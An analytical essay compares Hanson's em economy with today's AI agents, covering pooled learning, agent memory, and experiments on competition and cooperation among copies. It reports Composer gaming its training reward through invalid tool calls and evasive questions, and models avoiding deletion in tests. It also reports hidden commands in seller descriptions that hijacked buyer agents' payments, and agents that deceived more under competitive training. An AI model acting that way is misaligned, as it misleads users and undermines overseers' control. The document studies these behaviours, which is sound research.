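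*How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that a lead agent with helpers outperformed a single agent by 90 percent on the company's own research test. But systems with helpers typically used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while single agents used about 4 times as many. In a separate test of web browsing, the number of tokens explained 80 percent of the variation in performance, so much of the helpers' advantage may come from using more tokens. Early versions started as many as 50 helpers for simple questions, or searched endlessly for sources that did not exist.

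*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), from Google and MIT researchers, compared single agents with groups of agents on similar compute budgets. On financial analysis, which is easy to divide, a lead agent with helpers did about 81 percent better than a single agent. On planning tasks in which each step depended on the last, every multi-agent arrangement did 39 to 70 percent worse. Amdahl's law implies that extra agents can't speed up such work. With a fixed budget, they can also make the results worse, because messages between agents use tokens that a single agent could use for the task.

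### Workers who need not agree to end

An employer who relies on spurs needs a rested, loyal original who agrees to be copied. Each spur remembers agreeing, but she must still accept the arrangement in the evening, when she is about to end. Hanson's employers can look for people whose acceptance would last that long, because a thousand suitable originals could supply most of the economy. If Reason's reviewer is right that spurs would resist, there may be fewer suitable people than Hanson supposes, or employers may have to settle for less productive ones.

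The business case for discarding AI instances doesn't depend on finding such people. Instances don't tire, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. Operators end sessions early because long contexts are expensive or the task is finished. They don't need an instance's consent, since the model stops producing output when the software stops requesting tokens.

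Operators need instances to be reliable, as the empty placeholders in Bun showed. They would also have to spend more on monitoring if models tried to avoid deletion, as some have in tests. But when instances cause no trouble, operators have no commercial reason to find out whether being discarded matters to the instances, whereas an employer of ems would have to ask them.

### What counts as one AI individual

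Whether discarding an instance could wrong anyone depends first on whether language models have experiences, which nobody has established. If they do, it also matters what has those experiences. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) considers the model, the hardware and the individual conversation as candidates for what a user is talking to. A model can take part in thousands of conversations at once and appear to hold different views in each, so it is a poor candidate. The hardware is also a poor candidate, since one chip serves many users and a conversation can move between chips. Chalmers favors a virtual instance, or thread, that belongs to one conversation and can continue on different machines.

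The philosopher Jonathan Birch disagrees that a conversation gives us good reason to believe in a lasting individual. In *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025), he calls the impression of a companion who persists from one message to the next an illusion, because separate bursts of processing, possibly in different data centers, produce the replies. If there is any experience, he suggests, it might exist only in brief flickers, or it might belong to something very unlike the character users meet. Farrell, Gopnik and their coauthors see language models as a cultural technology like print, and on that view there may be no individual to look for.

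The number of individuals that ended during the Bun rewrite depends on which of these views is right. If the individual is the model, none ended, because the weights still exist. If it is the conversation, thousands may have ended, although someone could resume them from saved transcripts. If each token involves a separate, short-lived individual, at least 690 million ended.

Hanson's idea that an ending is only a kind of forgetting fits some AI instances better than others. When a spur ends, the original em continues and shares all of the spur's past except the last few hours. A fork has a similar relation to its lead. The reviewers in Sumner's project did not share the writer's past, because he deliberately kept the writer's context from them. If a shared past is what makes an ending harmless, discarding a fork is easier to justify than discarding a fresh helper, even though the fork loses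 a much longer context.

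## Engineering evidence on pooling what copies learn

An operator who discards an instance can still save some of what it learned about the job by keeping notes for later instances or training the model on a record of the session. An employer of ems could also ask for notes, but could not train other copies on one copy's experience.

### Train one em, then copy it

Copies of an em diverge and nobody can merge them, so when one copy studies tax law, the others learn nothing from it. Hanson expects employers to train one em and then copy it many times, which spreads the training cost over all the copies.

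He adds that employers will want consistent workers but varied trainees, because they need to copy only the best trainee. Suppose 100 copies of an em each train in a different way and their results follow a bell curve. The best will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so a wider spread produces a better winner. The other 99 may have learned useful things that the winner missed, but they can pass on only what they can explain.

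Ems could explain a good deal of what they learn to each other, since they talk and write as people do, and they can watch older copies of themselves do the same job. So the notes that one AI instance leaves for another have a close equivalent among ems, but training on pooled experience does not.

### Training one set of weights on many sessions

Training software can work out how a tiny change in each weight would have affected the result of a session. Engineers call this list of effects a gradient. If N instances run on the same weights θ, and g₁ to g_N are the gradients from their sessions, the software updates the weights by

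θ ← θ + η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)/N

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. If three sessions give gradients of +0.3, +0.1 and −0.1 for one weight, that weight rises by 0.1 · η, and every instance started afterwards uses the new value.

A single session is unreliable evidence, because a user may reject a good answer for an unrelated reason. Averaging over N sessions reduces this noise by a factor of the square root of N. A hundred sessions give an estimate ten times as precise as one session, but another tenfold improvement takes 10,000 sessions in total.

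Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains on its users' reactions in this way. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of their method, the model earns a reward of 0.75 when the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the programmer rejects it, and 0 when it suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for making a suggestion is

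0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best if it makes a suggestion only when p is above 25 percent. The gradient for one suggestion is

g = R · ∇ log π(a | s)

where R is the reward, s is the code the model saw, a is its suggestion and π(a | s) is the probability it gave to that suggestion. The last factor is the direction in which to move the weights to make the suggestion more probable. A positive reward moves them that way, and a negative one moves them the opposite way.

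This formula requires suggestions generated by the current weights, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version to users before it can collect data for the next one. Each round of release and data collection takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If users had previously accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 25 of 79, so the model had mostly learned when to suggest nothing.

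Cursor later used the method on Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours, using billions of tokens from user interactions each time. In a test comparing versions on real users, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent, and delays fell by 10.3 percent. The gains are small and the figures are the company's own, but they show that a business can pool experience from live use into one set of weights several times a day.

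Developers can also train variants separately and then merge them. The simplest method adds up the changes that each variant's training made to the original weights:

merged weights = θ₀ + λ₁(θ₁ − θ₀) + λ₂(θ₂ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the shared starting point, θ₁ and θ₂ are the variants, and each λ sets how much of a variant's training to keep. If legal training raised a weight by 0.4 and medical training lowered it by 0.4, merging the two equally would cancel both changes. Merging is even harder when the models don't share a starting point, because weights in the same position may have different functions in the two networks. Cursor avoids these problems by repeatedly updating a single model.

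### Notes for the next instance

Most agent memory doesn't change the model's weights. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that seems to remember that its user is vegetarian. A separate system has saved this fact as text and adds it to the context of each new conversation. Any number of instances can read the same text, so one user's correction can help other users.

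Snowflake's *Eliminate Agent Accuracy Loss with Long-Term Cortex Memory* demonstrates this with invented sales data. A user complained that an agent's order count looked too high. A language model processed the complaint and the agent's record, then generated a question about whether the count should exclude test orders. A person who knew the business confirmed that it should, and the system saved the rule. When a different user asked about another period, the agent retrieved the rule and correctly answered 5,451 orders. Without the rule, it answered 5,734.

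Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes a more automatic process called dreaming. Between sessions, a model reviews records of past work, corrects the notes and reorganizes them, for example into a wiki of linked pages. The next table combines figures from IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明* and Lorica's *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (2026). In the last two rows, the agent could already search the original documents, so the comparison measures only what the wiki added.

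| Task | Without memory or wiki | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Database questions, Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 |
| Database questions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 |
| 25 questions about 350,000 company documents | 54% | 61% |
| Questions about mergers | 73% | 87% |

For the company documents, increasing the number of sessions that dreaming covered from 2 to 128 raised the wiki's score from 13 to 48 percent. That was still below the 54 percent the agent reached by search alone.

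Storing everything may not help. theahura (2026), in *Agentics*, reports that letting agents search records of their past sessions had no benefit on software tasks when they had other forms of context. This is more convincing than most product claims because theahura's company had built a product on the assumption that such searches would help. The finished code and its documentation probably already contained most of what the agents needed.

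Shivam's *AI agents are turning past work into test beds and reusable knowledge* describes a Google project that turns the record of an earlier search for solutions into a simulator. Researchers can test a new search strategy against the recorded results without rerunning the original agent.

At the prices in the earlier software repair example, a 500-token note costs about 0.7 cents to include in a 40-step session. The fresh helper that looked for a bug cost about 70 cents. A note is worth including if it would save that search in more than about one session in a hundred. But a thousand such notes would cost about $7 a session, so the system has to choose which ones to include.

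Agents often fail to load the notes they need. Lorica describes an agent system that had stored a rule for every puzzle it was likely to see again, but loaded only six notes before each task. It loaded the right rule in only 40 of the 154 cases where that rule was available.

### How mistakes spread

A mistake in a shared note can affect every instance that reads it. In *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon*, Thomas reports that Claude recorded the wrong location for a building in a video game. It later relied on the note, misread its route and kept returning to places it had already visited. Claude reached the next city after a review checked the note against the session's history and corrected it, while a run without the correction did not. If a thousand instances had shared the note, all of them could have taken the wrong route.

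Correct notes can also go out of date. In a newsletter sponsored by a memory vendor, Bronsdon cites a test in which the facts changed after an agent recorded them. An agent that only added new notes scored 0.21, worse than the 0.31 of an agent with no memory, while one that retired outdated notes scored 0.95. The test reversed the facts completely, which favors a system built to retire old notes, but agents in ordinary offices also work with prices, staff and rules that change.

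Instances can damage accurate information when they write at the same time. In a contract analysis that Lorica describes, agents updating one shared table kept only 41 of 57 required facts. Reorganizing the information into one page per contract, with the terms quoted exactly, preserved all 57.

Anyone who can write to shared memory can plant false notes. Having a person approve every note, as in Snowflake's demonstration, reduces this risk but slows sharing. Updating weights has a similar weakness, because users can influence the model through their feedback. Engineers also can't find and remove a bad lesson in the weights as easily as they can delete a note.

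Composer learned bad behavior that nobody had deliberately taught it. Cursor originally discarded sessions in which Composer gave an invalid command to one of its tools, so those sessions never lowered its reward. Composer began to give invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the scoring in both cases. Because all instances ran on the same weights, each behavior could spread from a few sessions to the whole service within hours.

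### Forgetting, confidentiality and delay

The update rule uses only the sessions in the current batch. If none of them involve French, changes that improve the model's programming may damage its French. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. *When Memories Get Good*, a forum post, argues that attempts to update weights during use usually cause such forgetting or allow only very small changes. Developers can mix old training material with the new, or test for losses before release, as Cursor does.

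Frequent updates also make an agent harder to vet. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out that many evaluation and alignment methods assume a single model that doesn't change. If a safety evaluation takes a week and the developer updates the model every five hours, the evaluators will finish more than 30 versions behind. If each instance learned separately, the instances would diverge as Hanson's ems do, and evaluators would learn less about the others from testing one.

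Confidentiality limits how widely agents can share what they learn. A law firm may want all its own agents to know how a judge behaves, but not its rivals' agents. According to Anthropic's *Memory tool*, customers store the tool's notes on infrastructure they control, and some have contracts under which Anthropic doesn't keep the data after returning an answer. Anthropic can't train future models on data it hasn't kept. The lessons then stay within one firm, where they may be most useful anyway. For example, a rule about one company's test orders would be useless or harmful elsewhere.

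Retraining also has to wait for feedback. Composer's users usually respond within an hour of a suggested edit, so a five-hour cycle works. Jackson and his colleagues expect future agents to work for several hours before they return to the user. By the time the user responds, Cursor may already have replaced the version that did the work, and Cursor's training method works best on data from the current version. However, feedback on a finished job may be more informative than many reactions to single edits.

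### Patel's firm of copies and his saxophone lesson

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that pooling what copies learn could transform companies, but also that current models learn too poorly on the job to be good employees. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, he imagines a company run by copies of an AI version of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Copies handle customers, products and code, and a central "mega-Sundar" absorbs what all of them learn. Patel expects almost no miscommunication between them. A company could also copy a successful team, so good ways of working could spread much as successful genes do. He says the essay isn't about emulations, and he is only 25 percent sure that it roughly describes how such firms will work.

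Today's systems have only parts of this. Cursor's central model learns from many sessions, but mostly about one kind of work and from fairly simple feedback. Close copies can still coordinate badly, as the agents that lost 16 of 57 facts from a shared table did. Better software could fix that failure, and did in the contract task, but Patel's firm would need such fixes throughout the company.

Patel (Dwarkesh Podcast site, 2025) compares teaching a current language model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom gets one attempt and then leaves. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student has to play from the notes. Patel argues that no student would learn this way, and that users can teach a model only through such notes. He gives even odds that by 2032 an AI will learn white-collar work on the job as well as a person does.

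Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that training on feedback could resemble human learning, and that current models are worse mainly in degree. They need more examples than people do and are worse at judging their own work. Someone who had helped write the scenario *AI 2027* also replied, giving even odds of such learning by the end of 2028. In that scenario, developers add training on workplace data weekly at first and later daily. Cursor's updates are already more frequent, though for a much narrower kind of work.

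Evidence from 2026 weakens Patel's claim that notes are a poor way to teach. Claude's score on database questions rose by more than 0.18 with memory, and Lorica reports that clearer instructions for using memory raised an older model's score on another task from 0.364 to 0.641. But database questions depend on facts and rules that are easy to write down, so they don't test skills like a saxophonist's technique or an editor's sense of what an audience will like.

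One experiment comes closer to testing such skills. According to Lorica, researchers trained a model with 9 billion weights, shared by two users, under the guidance of a stronger model. Its success rate on puzzles it hadn't seen rose from about 18 to 62 percent, although part of the gain came from learning to use the agent software. The model had therefore learned more than the answers to particular puzzles. But the comparison is between the trained and untrained model, so it can't show how much the second user's experience added to the first's.

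In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel predicted that developers would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, but that human-level learning might take another five to ten years. Bronsdon reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced dreaming in 2026. This fits the first prediction fairly well, even if the companies don't call it continual learning, and the gains so far are too narrow to contradict the second.

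### Who gains from pooled experience

If a supplier of AI agents can recover what its short-lived instances learn, it doesn't have to limit them to tasks that teach them little, the way employers limit spurs. It also gets more from each instance as the number of instances grows.

Suppose every doubling of pooled experience makes all of a supplier's instances 5 percent more productive, and experience grows in proportion to the number of instances. A supplier with twice as many instances then gets 2.1 times the output, so it has increasing returns to scale. A supplier with ten times the experience of its nearest rival is about 18 percent more productive. If both pay the same rent for chips, the leader can set its price equal to the rival's cost and still earn about 18 percent more than it spends on compute. The price would then stay somewhat above the leader's compute cost even if the two competed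 fiercely.

Real gains may level off sooner. Patel expects the first thousand AI consultants to learn a lot, but the next thousand much less. How much less depends on how many useful lessons are rare. If a lesson comes up once in every k tasks on average, the chance that a supplier meets it at least once in n tasks is

1 − (1 − 1/k)^n

| Tasks handled | Chance of meeting a one-in-1,000 lesson | Chance of meeting a one-in-a-million lesson |
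|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | Almost 100% | 10% |
| 10 million | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

A supplier with 10 million tasks has a large advantage over one with 100,000 in learning rare lessons, but little advantage in learning common ones. Scale therefore matters most in work where rare problems are expensive.

*RL in Real Life* claims that a product that keeps learning from its users has "the biggest self-reinforcing product moat", though its publisher, Greylock, is a venture capital firm with a stake in such businesses. Patel is more doubtful, because earlier advantages of this kind, such as data from chatbot users, did little to reduce competition between model developers, and he expects rivals to copy any breakthrough in continual learning quickly. The advantage may also weaken because models are replaced often and Cursor's method needs fresh data from the current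 model. Older data can still help train a successor, but it can't fully replace fresh data.

The largest developer of base models may not have the most useful experience. The company that makes the code editor Cursor can see whether a programmer keeps an edit, while a developer that only supplies a model to someone else's editor may see just the request and the answer. Customers who keep their agents' notes as ordinary text can also give those notes to a competing model, so they lose little by switching. The few developers that already handle most AI use would therefore gain the most from pooling if the lessons go into their models' weights and they also own the products in which users accept or reject the work.

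## Experiments in which agents compete for work or approval

Several research teams have made model agents compete for jobs, sales or votes to see how competition affects their behavior. In most of these experiments, only an agent's tactics or instructions change and the weights stay the same, but em clans grow or shrink with their members' success. The closest equivalent for AI agents is an experiment in which success changes the weights, though training on customers' reactions may reward work that only seems good.

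### A simulated market for gig work

The earlier concentration figures from the gig-work simulation by Chiu and colleagues came from agents that acted at random. The researchers also ran the market with eight language models and two simple fixed strategies, for 100 rounds of 16 jobs each. In each round, an agent could either bid for work and win up to three jobs, or train, which closed a tenth of the gap between its skill and perfection. Agents saw one another's reputations and who had won earlier jobs, but not their rivals' true skills or bids.

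An agent's reputation for a type of job was

R = (r + W · a)/(r + s + W)

Here r is the total quality of an agent's past jobs, s is the total amount by which those jobs fell short of perfect, a is a newcomer's starting reputation, and W is the weight given to that starting reputation. In the standard setting, r and s shrink by 15 percent before each new result is added, so recent jobs count most. If a is 0.5 and W is 1, one perfect job raises a newcomer's reputation from 0.5 to 0.75, and a complete failure on the next job lowers it to 0.47.

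The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B won the largest share of the market, 15 percent. Its winning bids averaged 55 percent of the client's budget. GPT-5 bid 74 percent and earned nearly as much, $703 compared with $727. Llama 4 Maverick did worse than both fixed strategies.

When the platform revealed the previous round's winning prices, winning bids late in the simulation averaged 61 percent of the budget, compared with 71 percent when it kept them secret. Agents also trained less when the platform revealed prices. One group of agents lowered its bids from 93 to 62 percent of the budget as the weight clients gave to price rose from 0.1 to 0.9.

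This resembles the start of the fall in wages that Hanson predicts, but the simulation can't show where the fall would end. Chiu and his colleagues left out the cost of compute, so an extra job cost an agent nothing, and a price equal to cost would have been zero. Bids stayed far above zero even when clients cared about little except price. One likely reason is that the number of agents was fixed, whereas Hanson's lawyer can keep adding copies.

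To find which abilities helped agents win, the researchers then wrote a prompt that told an agent to assess its own skills, consider its rivals and plan several rounds ahead before each decision. In 25 markets where every language-model agent ran on GPT-5, agents with this prompt each took 14.3 percent of the market, compared with 9.7 percent for agents with only a standard instruction to reason step by step. During simulated recessions they trained in 25 percent of rounds, up from 9 percent in normal times, and returned to bidding when budgets recovered.

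A longer prompt might have helped only by giving agents hints about the market, so the researchers tested the hints and the three-part structure separately. Agents with the standard instruction got a 4.3 percent market share, compared with 5.0 percent with hints alone, 6.2 percent with the structure alone, and 7.9 percent with both. This kind of competition selects prompts, which an operator can copy from a rival in minutes if they leak. Once everyone uses the same prompt, nobody gains market share from it.

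### Buyers that take the first offer

What competition rewards depends on how buyers choose. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, describe a simulated market built at Microsoft, in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for restaurants or contractors. A customer's gain from a purchase is

U = V · F − P

where V is what a suitable order is worth to her, P is the price, and F is 1 if the order meets all her requirements and 0 if it misses any of them.

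When the shopping agents received the three best-matching businesses, the strongest models came close to the highest possible total gain. When the agents had to search for themselves, they chose worse as the number of results grew. Going from 3 results to 100 cut customers' total gain by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o and by 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.

Every model accepted the first offer it received in 60 to 100 percent of cases. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a seller a 10- to 30-fold advantage. With such buyers, a seller may gain more from paying for faster token generation than from cutting its price, so there is less pressure on prices to fall towards the cost of compute.

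Some sellers also tried to cheat, with invented awards, fake reviews or commands to the buyer's agent hidden in the business description. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of this. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models did not, and hidden commands often redirected all their payments to the cheating seller. The profit from deception therefore depends partly on which model the buyer uses. The agents did not learn or multiply between rounds, so the experiment measures what buyers would reward but not how sellers would change in response.

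*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,583 emails between agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. Each agent started with $500 and instructions to run a profitable business. The instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception. Using a language model and the simulator's records, the researchers classified 12.6 percent of the emails as false, manipulative, collusive or threatening.

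Agents sent more bad emails when they were short of stock. But across 13 models, Li and colleagues found no sign that a model's rate of bad emails depended on the profit it made when running a business alone. If that also holds for profits under competition, the covariance in the Price equation is close to zero, and copying the most profitable models wouldn't make dishonesty more common. However, 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

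### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two agents with different private strengths and weaknesses bid for a client's business in each of 50 scenarios. GPT-4o played both the client, who saw only the bidders' claims, and an auditor, who knew the truth. An agent then reviewed the session and rewrote its instructions once.

Six models that nobody had told to deceive won an average of 6 percent of contracts before the rewrite and 37 percent after it. The share of an agent's turns that contained a falsehood rose from 48 to 63 percent. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that a rare alternative could not displace it. A single rewrite can't establish that, because it takes many rounds to see whether an alternative spreads. The models had also lied in 84 to 94 percent of sessions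 before the rewrite, which left few honest sessions for it to change.

Other agents in the experiment had instructions to look for honest strategies, and Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract under those instructions. But the auditor counted more than five false claims per session from these agents, compared with fewer than four from agents that had revised their instructions freely. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher count as persuasive effort, but they define it as a number of deceptive claims. By that definition, the experiment had no honest strategy to compare with a dishonest one, so Gemini's wins don't contradict the claim that deception wins.

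### Training on what an audience prefers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) changed the weights of two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, by training them on three tasks: pitching a product, campaigning for a candidate and posting about a news story. For each of 1,024 products, candidates or stories, a model wrote competing messages, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini from short biographies chose between them. One training method made the model more likely to write the messages that most of the audience preferred. A second method also trained the model to predict the audience's comments.

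The table gives results for the second method on 1,024 new cases per task. A win rate of 50 percent would mean training made no difference. The models were instructed to stay truthful, and GPT-4o judged whether their messages were false or misleading.

| Task | Model | Win rate against the untrained model | False or misleading before | False or misleading after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
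| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Falsehoods became more common in five of the six cases. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product listing gave no material, and another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Both models also used more populist rhetoric in campaign messages and encouraged unsafe behavior more often in posts.

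El and Zou summarize the sales result as a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing. The figures come from different training methods, and the first measures how often the audience preferred a pitch, since nobody bought anything. The 14 percent rise is from about 23 misleading pitches to 27 out of 1,024, which could easily be chance. The increase in Qwen's false posts, from about 17 to 49, is much harder to attribute to chance.

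The added falsehoods can't explain most of the trained models' success. Even if each one had raised the chance of winning from 50% to 100%, Qwen's extra false posts would have added about 1.6 percentage points to its win rate, which rose by 7.5 points. For Llama's sales pitches, the same calculation gives less than 0.2 points of a 5.9-point rise. The models probably won mainly through better or livelier writing, and some also became less truthful.

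Selection among messages can't explain the whole increase in falsehoods. Keeping the better of two messages can at most double the frequency of a rare trait, because at least one of the two must already have it. Under the simpler training method, Qwen's false posts became 2.4 times as common. If the rate was similar on the training stories, the model did more than imitate the winners. It may have learned to prefer vivid details and then invented some. Copying a successful em would not add new habits in this way.

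The results also depend on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with demographic profiles, misleading pitches still increased by 18 percent on average, and populist rhetoric by 19 percent on average. False campaign claims didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell by about 6 percent.

### Mixed results in 2026

Two later experiments also changed the weights, though neither repeats El and Zou's exactly. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that agents that bargained more successfully also deceived more, and that reinforcement learning, which makes well-rewarded behavior more probable, increased both their success and their deception. The reward depended only on the outcome of the bargain, so it did not directly reward lying. When both sides trained together, they did worse overall.

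*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found no clear effect from a similar kind of training. The rate of deception rose by only 2 percentage points after 50 training steps that rewarded business success, and fell by 2 after 50 steps that rewarded honesty. Training this short might have changed little regardless of what it rewarded. In a separate test, fine-tuning on examples chosen for honest outcomes made the model lie less often. The direction of change therefore seems to depend on what the trainer rewards and for how long, not on competition alone.

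### Buyers who find out

The best evidence that El and Zou's results extend beyond simulations comes from people who compared Llama's sales pitches before and after training. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent, almost the same as the simulated audience's figure. But they only read the pitches and never received the products, so they couldn't discover, for example, that a watch case wasn't silicone.

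None of these experiments let buyers use a product and then decide whether to return, which can determine whether lying is profitable. Suppose an honest pitch sells to 50 percent of customers and a false one to 56 percent. Each sale earns $10 at once, and a customer who stays brings in another $100 later. The honest pitch is worth $55 per customer approached. The false pitch is worth $61.60 if no buyer discovers the lie, but less than $55 if more than about 12 percent of buyers discover it and leave. If customers never come back, as with many souvenir shops, the false pitch always earns more.

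Buyers can also learn to correct for a seller's exaggeration. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tested eight models on a standard game in which an adviser knows the true number but wants the listener to believe a higher one. By default, the models tended to report the truth plus a constant. If a seller always adds 10 to a product's quality score, a buyer who has noticed subtracts 10, so the exaggeration has no effect. The models could also give deliberately vague answers, which is the recommended strategy for this game in theory, but doing so usually left them worse off than telling the truth when the listener had learned their habits.

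Simulated judges add another uncertainty. A language model may favor writing that resembles its own, and a trained seller can learn to exploit that bias. El and Zou point out that this would be less of a flaw if AI agents did people's shopping, because the simulated buyers would then resemble the real ones. Even then, a shop's customers could complain, sue or warn others, which the simulated buyers could not. OpenAI's fine-tuning service also rejected El and Zou's training job on election material, a kind of restriction that their simulation lacked. Whether developers resist competitive pressure in their own training depends on their incentives and policies.

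### What a decisive experiment would measure

A better test of selection among lineages would start with many variants of one model. Researchers would measure each variant's honesty and obedience to its owner on tasks unrelated to the market. The variants would then sell to people who spend their own money, use what they buy, and can ask for a refund or switch to another seller. After each round, the researchers would run more instances of the variants that earned more, and after several rounds they would measure honesty and obedience again on the same tasks.

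A control group would grow at random, regardless of earnings, to show how much change comes from luck. Some successful variants would also train on records of their own sales while others stayed unchanged, to separate the effect of selection from that of further training. Running the market with and without public reviews would show how far informed buyers can make honesty profitable.

The experiment would have to run long enough for repeat business to matter, perhaps months. It would also have to report honesty and obedience separately, because a sales agent may lie to customers out of obedience to its owner.

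## Experiments and incidents on how copies treat one another

Copies of the same worker can compete for a client as hard with one another as with anyone else. Hanson expects em clans to limit this rivalry. Carl Shulman argued that selection would even favor copies that willingly die for one another. AI agents already work in large groups of copies, so researchers can observe whether sharing weights makes them cooperate.

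### Groups that sacrifice their members

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations that are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Many of its advantages come from deleting copies freely. The group can save an emulation at its most productive moment, run a fresh copy of that state for each short task and delete the copy afterwards, much as Hanson's employers use spurs. It can also try different training on thousands or millions of copies, build the next generation from the best and delete the rest. Emulations that cared mainly about their own survival would rather escape than be deleted.

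Members of a superorganism can also trust one another, because they start with the same motives, which the group can test exhaustively, and each agrees to be deleted before its values drift. Such a group could keep the price of its labor up by limiting how many copies it makes, without the central control that Hanson's family of lawyers might need.

Shulman thinks some people already hold views that would let them accept deletion. In a survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. Someone who believes this might see deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion the way a soldier accepts death for her country.

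Competition would then favor such people. When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, a group that is modestly more productive can outbid everyone else for that hardware. Superorganisms could also take greater risks in war. Shulman imagines an attack that destroys the enemy but kills 90 percent of the attacker's own population. People who care about their own survival would see a 90 percent chance of death, but a superorganism could treat the losses as routine replacement. If its population doubled every month, it would recover in a little over three months.

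The same unity could make a government very hard to remove. Billions of copies with identical values could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force, and replacing them regularly would keep their loyalties from changing. They could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent dictatorship.

But superorganisms could also make treaties easier to enforce. Two governments that distrust each other could form inspection teams with copies from both sides and regularly restore the inspectors to a saved state so that they couldn't take secrets home. Shulman thinks such agreements could stop competition from forcing ems to adopt risky changes to their minds that might eventually remove most of what humans value. Because the winners' values might last, he recommends selecting and training the earliest emulations for benevolence.

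### Hanson's reply

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson agrees that coordination can bring huge gains but doubts that large groups can achieve it by sharing values. Teams and firms share values more than nations do, although nations also have much to gain from unity. Even creatures with identical values can coordinate badly. When parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may diverge too, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources.

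Shulman's remedy is to replace copies before they drift, but short-lived copies can't adapt to different jobs, and nobody can merge what they learn. The em who is best on average may be much worse at each task than the best specialist. This objection is weaker for AI agents, because a developer can train one set of weights on many instances' sessions.

Hanson thinks that contracts and property rights would achieve most of the same gains more cheaply. An em could agree before being copied that the copy's life will end when the copy can no longer pay for hardware. Ems would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from other clans, and applying the same rules within a clan would cost little more. He accepts that workers copied from one highly trained em would coordinate somewhat better, but sees no reason this would unite a whole civilization.

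### Games between copies

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested whether language models cooperate more when they think they are playing against themselves. In each of 20 rounds, two players receive 10 points each and put some of them into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally. If a player contributes C and both players together contribute T, the player's gain is

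(10 − C) + 1.6 · T/2

A player gets back only 0.8 points for each point they contribute, so they earn more by keeping their points, whatever the other player does. But each player earns 16 points if both contribute everything and only 10 if neither contributes anything.

Playing against a copy may change this reasoning. Suppose a player must contribute everything or nothing, and expects the other to make the same choice with probability q. Contributing everything earns 8 + 8q points on average, while contributing nothing earns 18 − 8q. Contributing is better if q is above 62.5 percent, so even a selfish player could have a reason to cooperate with a copy. Decision theorists disagree about whether this argument is sound, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's.

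Long and Teplica paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3. They told each model either that its partner was another AI agent or, falsely, that its partner was itself. They also told each model to prioritize collective welfare, told it to prioritize its own payoff, or gave it only the rules. In a second version, they reworded the instructions, stopped asking for reasoning before each move and stopped repeating who the partner was. The table shows how many more points per round each model contributed when told it was playing itself rather than another AI agent, in games where both players had the same instructions.

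| Model | Collective, first version | Collective, second version | Selfish, first version | Selfish, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | −0.47 | +2.98 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | −0.26 | +3.25 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +0.35 | +1.96 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | −0.08 | +2.64 | −0.63 |

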